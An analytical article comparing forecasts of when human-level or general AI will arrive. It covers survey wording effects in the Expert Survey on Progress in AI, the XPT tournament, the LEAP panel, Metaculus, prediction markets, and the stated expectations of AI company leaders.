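| FAOL | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years |
| FAOL | Fixed years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

For HLMI, the fixed-years format doubles the forecast wait. Respondents give a 10% chance after 10 years instead of 5, and a 50% chance after 40 years instead of 20, or in 2063 instead of 2043. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves to the answers, with 34 years in the fixed-years format and 17 in the other. The published median of 2047 falls between the two formats' estimates because it combines them.

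Fixed-years questions produced later dates than fixed-probabilities questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they also do so for narrower milestones. For example, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues report this effect but don't explain it. People may be reluctant to give a high probability for any particular near-term year, but willing to name such a year when given the probability. Respondents might also treat the periods in the question as a hint about which answers are sensible.

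The fixed-years format causes a further problem for FAOL because its longest period is 50 years, ending in 2073, and the median respondent gave FAOL only a 10% chance by then. Most people in this half of the sample therefore never indicated when they thought FAOL would become more likely than not. The organisers estimated that date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and extending it beyond the last one. Other families of curves give nearly the same combined result, but they also require extrapolation. The HLMI median of 2047 falls well within the periods that respondents considered, so it depends less on extrapolation.

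The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13-year revision between 2022 and 2023. The revision is still real, because the organisers used both formats in both years. Even the format that produced later dates in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. So the surveys can detect a change in researchers' expectations, even though the forecast dates depend heavily on the format.

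### Region and workplace

In all three survey rounds from 2016 to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2016 the Asian group expected it in 30 years and the North American group in 74. The 11-year difference from 2023 is between Asia and all other regions combined, so it can't be compared directly with the 44-year gap in 2016.

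Where respondents studied has a limited effect on the overall median. About 39% of the 2023 respondents who answered the HLMI question and gave a region had studied in Asia. With an 11-year difference between regions, raising that share by ten percentage points would move the average by only about one year, while changing the question format moves it by 17 years.

The effect of workplace is less clear. Grace and colleagues report a significant difference in HLMI dates only between regions, but some of their comparisons used small groups. For instance, they split respondents by citation count into four groups of only about 50 to 60 people each, so they could have missed a difference of several years.

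Interviews suggest that where researchers work may affect their forecasts after all. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, some at universities and others at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. The group was small and hand-picked, and someone can doubt explosive growth yet still expect HLMI early. But ESPAI's "industry" category includes many people who don't work on the most advanced models, so its results could easily miss a difference between staff at those companies and everyone else.

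### Do researchers have a belief to measure?

Such large wording effects might mean that most AI researchers have no settled view on when HLMI will arrive and make up an answer on the spot. Or they might have a rough view that each question measures with some error, in which case averaging many answers might recover it.

The sceptical reading has a good deal of support. Few respondents had thought much about the question before they took the survey. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 results "full of contradictions", and the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is hard to explain if respondents had thought carefully about either.

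Grace and colleagues accept that the wording effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, but they point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other settings. Averaging works when people's errors differ, because overestimates offset underestimates, but not when the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. The survey had 875 people in one HLMI format and 837 in the other, enough to average out most individual error. The two groups' forecasts were still 17 years apart, and a larger sample would have measured that gap more precisely without closing it.

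Merging the formats doesn't remove the problem either. The merged date is right only if one format gives dates that are too early and the other gives dates that are too late by about the same amount, and there is no reason to think they do. If the organisers had given the fixed-years format to two-thirds of the respondents instead of half, the published median would have been later than 2047 even though nobody's opinion had changed.

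Still, respondents do have some belief about when HLMI will arrive. If they were answering at random, they would not have given nearly the same date in 2016 and 2022 and then, after a year of striking progress, moved it earlier by more than a decade. The same regional difference would not have persisted through three surveys either. Zhang and colleagues checked this more directly by resurveying some of the 2016 respondents, whose median moved from 2062 to 2076. That shift is noticeable, but the group was too small to distinguish it from chance, and the new date was still in the same part of the century.

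Even when researchers give similar answers to different wordings of a question, it is hard to tell how firmly they believe them. The same survey asked in four ways about the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. The median was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that the finding is robust. Researchers may have firmer opinions about extinction than about dates, or they may be choosing 5% as a convenient way to say "unlikely, but not negligible". Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, themselves cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

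The evidence best fits a vague belief among researchers that HLMI is decades rather than centuries away, and they have recently come to expect it sooner. It does not support treating 2047 as accurate to within a few years. A better test would ask each researcher about both milestones in both formats, point out any conflicting answers and ask for revisions. So far the organisers have given different versions to different random groups, which shows that the groups' answers conflict but not how any one researcher would resolve the conflict.

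### Which date gets quoted

Most people who cite the survey give only the HLMI date, so readers rarely learn about this problem. Six of the seven papers in Adamczewski's count gave only that date. Two of those six are about the economics of transformative AI, where a forecast about occupations seems at least as relevant as one about tasks.

The press did much the same. VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran a headline giving a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within 20 years, and mentioned the date for occupations only in the body of the article.

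AI Impacts, which organises the surveys, has been more open about how much the wording moves the dates. When it announced the 2022 results, it gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence as its headline figure, but admitted in the same sentence that it was "biasedly" leaving out the answers about full automation of labour, which had been much later in 2016. In its public summary of the 2023 survey, it gave both dates and noted how different they were.

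There are reasons to prefer the HLMI figure. More than twice as many people answered that question, the median requires less extrapolation, and it is closer to forecasts from other sources. But agreement with other forecasts is a poor reason to drop a result from a survey meant to find out what researchers think. Quoting 2047 alone also leaves out the best evidence of how uncertain that number is.

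Both questions told respondents to ignore adoption, so the 69-year difference between the dates should not include the time businesses take to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues report both dates in their review, but they lead with 2047 and incorrectly describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". This can make the gap look smaller than it is, because it suggests that much of the difference could be adoption time.

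## How do tournaments, panels and prediction platforms arrive at their dates?

Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) spend about sixteen minutes on it and receive $50 whether or not their forecasts prove right. Forecasting tournaments, standing panels and prediction platforms require more thought and try to reward accuracy. For next year's benchmark scores, organisers can wait for the result and reward whoever came closest, but they can't yet do this for AGI in 2060. Some projects therefore reward forecasters for predicting each other's opinions, while others make them wait for a result that may take decades.

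### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Only some of the experts worked on AI, while others specialised in nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general.

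Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team read another team's arguments before its members made their final forecasts. Prizes for good written arguments gave participants a reason to improve other people's forecasts as well as their own.

For questions about the distant future, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards a forecaster for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Suppose two skilled groups must each guess the other's median probability of AGI by 2050 without communicating. They can't agree on an arbitrary number, so each group's best guess is its own careful estimate of the true probability.

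This scoring method discourages a forecaster from reporting her own belief when she thinks the others are wrong. If she believes the chance is 30% but expects them to say 5%, she scores best by predicting 5%. Her better information improves her score only if she can persuade the others, which is one reason to combine this kind of scoring with team debate.

The spread of superforecasters' answers shrank by 38% on one AGI question and 42% on another. They may have learned from each other, or the scoring may have encouraged them to agree. AI experts' answers moved further apart over the same months, though only nine experts answered one question and five the other.

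### The XPT's dates

One question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would be publicly known to meet four conditions:

- it reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine;
- it answers questions well across many fields of expertise;
- it does well on interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS;
- it learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

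Another asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by a given year that AGI exists. This avoids a long definition of AGI by letting one person decide.

| Median forecast, October 2022 | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, year (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
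| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures puts the superforecasters' 50% point for Bostrom's affirmation in the late 2070s and the experts' in the mid-2050s. These numbers come from far fewer than 169 people, since at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the question about advanced AI, and no more than 15 experts answered the one about Bostrom.

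After the tournament, the organisers asked about AGI more directly in a survey without teamwork or rewards for accuracy. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation caused by AI. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. Yet the superforecasters had already given about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

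Some of the survey's answers are inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The later deadline includes the earlier one, so at least some people must have contradicted themselves. Similarly, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, although only about 26% had given it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Skilled forecasters who had spent months on these subjects were still sensitive to how questions were worded, much like the researchers in ESPAI.

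The teams made familiar arguments. Those for early dates included the pace of recent progress and the possibility that larger models would keep improving predictably. Others argued that AGI would need new breakthroughs, and someone suggested that we may live in a simulation where building it is impossible.

Hadshar cautions that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technology or distant dates. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off on recent AI progress, both expecting too little.

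### A panel that answers repeatedly

In June 2025 the same institute began monthly surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen largely because policymakers would be likely to consult them. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community.

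Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations of their forecasts. For most quantities they give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates, which show how uncertain they are. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people responded. For 264 experts and superforecasters, it could compare answers between the first and eighth surveys.

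The eighth survey, Wave 8, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute kept to its strict definition: a system on sale must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The comparison is with how professionals performed in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise if AI tools make people better at their jobs. (A footnote in the same article describes the milestone differently: the system must beat the best human, not just the 90th percentile, at the great majority of non-physical work.)

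Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

### Removing the condition

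The experts gave a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100, so their overall median is later than 2050. It is the year by which the forecast conditional on arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of the remaining 80% is 50%.

That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so a straight line between them gives roughly 2057 or 2058.

| By the end of | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
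|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the superforecasters' curve has a similar shape, their overall median is in the mid-2050s instead of 2047.

Another Wave 8 question is closer to transformative AI, which none of these years is a date for. It used statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity ranks as a technology of the century and agriculture as a technology of the millennium. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching the millennium level by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching the highest level, alongside the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 in the table. The two answers are compatible, since AI could transform society before it can outdo strong professionals in every office job.

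### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP's AGI date is a forecast of when most panelists will agree that a system meets the conditions for AGI. They might not agree until years after a system has met every condition, or a persuasive product might convince them too early. The institute plans to run the surveys only until 2028, so someone would have to reconvene the panel to settle a forecast for 2050.

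Asking about future opinion has already caused trouble once. In the first version of their report, released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Four days later, Bouchard began raising objections to the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The most serious was that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was.

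A predicted vote share is different from a chance of winning. As Bouchard pointed out, an election model that predicts a candidate will get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of victory.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 25% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. Her expected vote share for "rapid" is therefore 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%, or 27.5%. A second panelist gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but expects 90% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 24% if it doesn't. His expected vote share is 27.3%. They would give almost the same answer, although the first thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as the second does.

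The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored this question by squared error, as titotal notes in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and under that rule panelists should report the average. Under absolute error, the first panelist's best answer would have been 10%, the most likely vote share. Few people are likely to work this out partway through a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it.

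By 2 December the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show how respondents understood the question when they answered.

The institute's researchers defend this type of question because, although people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, the panel's votes will be countable, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, adds that a panelist who will always insist on "rapid" can still usefully predict what the others will say. He also objects that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. This last point is one titotal accepts, but titotal replies that a single answer mixes a panelist's view of AI with her view of the panel,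 and suggests asking for each separately.

That would be an easy improvement to the AGI question too, although the AGI question is already better than the one about scenarios because it asks for a probability, namely that a majority will agree. The majority could still be wrong. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and expects a false alarm 20% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the panel declares rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. For AGI, the probability that a majority agrees could be higher or lower than the probability of AGI itself, and the published answers don't show which the panelists expect.

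Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress by 2030, which might have pulled everyone's answers upward. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

### Written criteria on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus instead tries to specify the event so precisely that anyone could check whether it has happened. One of its two main AGI questions asks about "weakly general" AI. The other, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020), posted in August 2020, sets a higher bar. Each question requires one unified system to meet all of its conditions. The XPT's question about advanced AI sets a bar between these two.

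| | Metaculus, weakly general AI | XPT, advanced AI | Metaculus, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test | Passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences; 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section | Answers questions well in many fields | At least 75% in every subject of the MMLU question set, and 90% on average |
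| Programming | None | Does well on interview-level APPS problems | 90% on interview-level APPS problems at the first attempt |
| Other | Learns *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Learns *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play | Assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body |

In mid-2026 the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For general AI the median was November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,800 people had forecast on the first question and 1,900 on the second. The site combines each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones.

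80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* lists the XPT superforecasters under the same definition as Metaculus, but the XPT's milestone was easier because it didn't require the robot. When the tournament closed in October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. Anyone who agreed with both should have put the XPT's milestone somewhere in between. The XPT medians were later than both, at 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts.

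80,000 Hours criticises Barnett's definition for being too strict and too loose at once. An AI that could do any remote job would fail if it couldn't assemble the car. On the other hand, a system could pass every test without being able to work independently on a long project or make a scientific discovery, and those abilities matter most for transformative AI. Metaculus users themselves don't seem to equate AGI with an industrial revolution. Asked about world economic growth five years after AGI, their median was 7.4% a year. That would be extraordinary, but it is half the 15% that the XPT's follow-up survey required for transformative AI. (Only 35 people had answered.)

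Exact criteria still leave room for human judgment. For the weakly general question, the rules in Our World in Data (2023) accept a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The official date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, which could be well before the vote. The question could also stay open even though a model can meet every condition, because no company has tested it on the 1984 video game that the criteria include.

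Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the AGI questions attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Such selection may matter a great deal even among excellent forecasters. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a long-standing interest in AI, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The XPT's superforecasters had earlier given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by the same year. Samotsvety's definition, which required passing a demanding Turing test, was easier to meet, and ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

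Metaculus users also have little to gain from being accurate about later dates. The general AI question closes on 24 December 2199, so a user who correctly predicts a very late arrival may never see a final score.

### Prices instead of forecasts

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 40 cents, people usually infer that traders give the event a 40% chance. Manifold, the largest site for AGI markets, uses play money.

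Manifold's criteria vary from market to market. The prominent *AGI When?* market resolves to the year in which an AI passes a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Another set of markets, one for each coming year, defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that such differences may explain why Manifold and Metaculus disagree, and finds the broader definition closer to what people mean by AGI, though more subjective.

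These sources are not independent. The description of *AGI When?* refers traders to a Metaculus question for testing criteria and quotes Metaculus's forecast. XPT teams also cited other people's timelines as evidence. When these sources agree, some may be following others. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in several independent methods.

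Some of the markets also have very few traders. Manifold's copy of Barnett's question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, uses the same criteria but attracted 23 traders, against about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus. With so few traders, a single determined one can move the price. The market showed an expected year of 2036, which is an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival pulls it past the median.

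Real money should attract more careful traders, but long waits make it expensive to use. A contract might pay $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI has arrived by then. Someone who buys "yes" at a price of y ties up that money for 14 years, and whoever takes the other side ties up 1 − y. In a savings account at 4% interest, either sum would grow by a factor of 1.04¹⁴, or 1.73. An optimist who gives AGI by that date a probability of p therefore gains from buying only if p is greater than 1.73y, and a pessimist who gives it a probability of q gains from taking the other side only if 1 − q is greater than 1.73(1 − y).

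Adding the two conditions gives p − q > 0.73, so the optimist's and pessimist's probabilities must differ by more than 73 percentage points before both can expect to beat the savings account. For a one-year contract, a difference of just over 4 points is enough. Long-dated markets are thin partly because few pairs of people disagree by more than 73 points.

The price can then be far from what anyone believes. Suppose everyone gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 6 cents, and buying "no" only if "yes" costs more than about 48 cents. At any price in between, nobody has a reason to trade, so nothing pushes the price towards 10 cents.

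Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money tied up, and traders can sell before the deadline. But someone who plans to sell next year cares mostly about what other traders will think by then, which again makes the price a forecast of opinion. If the contract pays out as soon as AGI arrives, only the sceptics have to wait until 2040, which tends to leave unlikely events overpriced. But optimists may pay less for the contract if they expect money to matter less once AGI has arrived, which would lower the price.

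The wait affects shorter contracts less. TechBullion reports that in January 2026, traders on the real-money exchange Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. It also gives a price of 9% for AGI by 2027 on Polymarket, another exchange. The Kalshi contract covers only OpenAI, so the chance that some company achieves AGI by 2030, under the same definition, must be at least as high.

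## What do AI developers themselves expect?

The leaders of AI companies rarely answer the questions that surveys, tournaments and platforms put to everyone else. They state their expectations in essays, interviews and announcements, and each chooses the milestone and the wording. Their statements are of four kinds:

- a probability, such as a 50% chance by 2028;
- a best guess, meaning a year or range the speaker expects, with no probability attached;
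- a company goal, which is a date the company is working towards;
- a claim that something could happen by a certain date.

Summaries of developers' expectations tend to merge different kinds of statement. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of the top laboratories expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, summarising LEAP's first surveys, gives industry leaders' prediction of human-level AI as 2026 to 2029. Few of the statements behind these ranges are probabilities, and the rest can't be placed on a distribution of arrival dates without guesswork.

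### What the leaders have said

Anthropic made its most precise statement in March 2025, when it told the White House, in recommendations for a national AI plan, that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use every interface available to a person doing digital work. It would reason on its own through tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. The forecast is a best guess, and its definition of powerful AI is unusually detailed, but Anthropic did not specify a test for whether a system matches a Nobel Prize winner.

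Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given several forecasts. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. In February 2026, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a 90% chance of powerful AI arriving within ten years, and a roughly 50% chance of it taking one to three.

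Dario Amodei's newest statements don't give a date for transformative AI. In September 2026 he called AI's "exponential" progress a warning sign, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). He also argued that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). An extra year or two would matter much more if that level were three years away than if it were thirty, so he presumably thinks it is close, but these statements are too imprecise to yield a median forecast.

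OpenAI has set dates for specific goals rather than for AGI. On 28 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). The researcher would handle entire research projects on its own (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In a post on X, Altman gave the exact deadline as March 2028 and added that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

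OpenAI has kept the same deadline since then but changed how it describes the goal. In a plan published in June 2026, it wrote that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its own researchers, which is a weaker claim about a less demanding event. In September 2026, OpenAI again promised "an automated AI researcher" by March 2028, this time working under human supervision. It also announced that by its own measurements it had met the intern goal, defining an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

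Altman has been less precise about what lies beyond AGI. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was possible within "a few thousand days" but might take longer. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he distinguished more carefully between his best guess and what he thought could happen. He wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world.

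Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, moved his forecast for AGI earlier during 2026. At Davos in January, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. In June, he estimated around 2030, plus or minus a year, according to InternetUA's *AGI може з'явитися до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. By October, he expected AGI within two to three years, or roughly late 2028 to late 2029, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

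Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. This is a more definite test than other leaders offer, but it is far harder to meet than his definition, because nearly every person would fail it.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of that year and would happen no later than 2027. In October 2025, he also gave xAI's forthcoming model Grok 5 a 10% chance, "and rising", of achieving AGI, which he did not define.

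Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has been the vaguest. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". Two months later, defending Meta's spending on data centres, he gave the hypothetical example of a company that plans for superintelligence in five years and is badly placed when it turns out to be possible in three.

| Speaker and date | Milestone | Timing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
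| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Best guess |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years | Best guess |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | As little as one or two years | Could happen |
| Amodei, February 2026 | About the same | 90% within ten years, about 50% within one to three | Probability |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | A few thousand days | Could happen |
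| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade | Probability |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The same | Two to three years | Best guess |
| Musk, March 2024 | Smarter than any single human | 2025 | Best guess |
| Musk, October 2025 | AGI, undefined, from Grok 5 | 10% | Probability |
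| Musk, January 2026 | Smarter than any human | Perhaps 2026, 2027 at the latest | Could happen (2026), best guess (2027) |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight" | Could happen |

### Goals and possibilities are not medians

The 2023 survey's pooled forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A researcher who shares that view could truthfully say that HLMI "could arrive by 2027". If a chief executive says the same thing and a journalist takes 2027 as the executive's median estimate, the executive and the researcher will seem to be twenty years apart, though their forecasts may be the same.

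Even experts sometimes mistake a statement about what is possible for a forecast. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". He converted Altman's few thousand days into roughly six to nine years and concluded that they did not disagree. But Altman had written only that superintelligence was possible in that time, so he could have held the same view as LeCun or a much more cautious one.

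A company's goal is also hard to convert into a forecast. Suppose a company privately thinks it has a 30% chance of building an automated researcher by March 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. March 2028 may still be a sensible target, because an ambitious date helps managers decide what to fund and gives staff something to work towards. But anyone who reads that date as the company's median forecast overstates the chance of success by then by 20 percentage points and puts the median almost two years too early. The error can also go the other way, because a company that wants to be seen keeping its promises may pick a date it is 80% sure of meeting.

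Whether a company meets its goals also depends on what it decides to do. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that society would need limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself without human input, may go. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he admitted he was not very confident of "full RSI" going well for people. An automated researcher is a large step towards full RSI. If OpenAI misses March 2028 because it or a government chose to slow down, the miss will not show that the technology was harder than the company expected.

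Best guesses are easier to interpret, but someone who names a single year could still mean the most likely year, the median or the average. Most arrival-date distributions have a long tail of late dates, so the most likely year is earlier than the median, and the median is earlier than the average.

### How the statements come about

Most leaders give arrival times relative to the day they speak, and the relative form goes stale. Kanchwala's article of October 2026 lists Amodei's "two to three years" next to Hassabis's "two to three years", under a heading to the effect that others agree. Amodei had said it 21 months earlier. His range ran from January 2027 to January 2028, and Hassabis's runs from October 2028 to October 2029, so the ranges do not even overlap. (Kanchwala does give the date of Amodei's remark and warns that the definitions differ.)

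Nobody asks AI developers the same question at regular intervals, so it is hard to tell whether they have changed their minds or only their wording. Hassabis went from giving a 50% chance of arrival by the end of the decade to expecting arrival in two to three years. He has clearly become more confident, but we can't tell by how much. If, in January and again in October, he had given the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival, we could measure the change.

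There is no rule for deciding when the forecast event has happened. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Twelve days later, in an interview with Fortune, Sam Altman accepted a definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but called arguments over whether AI is there yet "pedantic" (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

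OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave AGI legal consequences, and the version signed in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any announcement that OpenAI had achieved it. By the time Astra came out, AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract, according to Brockman. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

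Without a rule, a speaker can even say that an event has happened and later say that it is still to come. In 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said that the singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding and control, had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In December he told the podcast's hosts that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and that he could make no confident prediction about 2029. He may have meant slightly different things each time, but a survey respondent who moved an event from the past into the future would fail a consistency check.

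Developers also choose when to announce their forecasts. Altman announced the research goals on the day OpenAI completed its restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI published its June 2026 plan, which includes the March 2028 date, on the day it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) doubts that this was a coincidence and observes that OpenAI tends to pair big corporate steps with grand visions. In early December 2026, Altman promised, without giving a date or a test, that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

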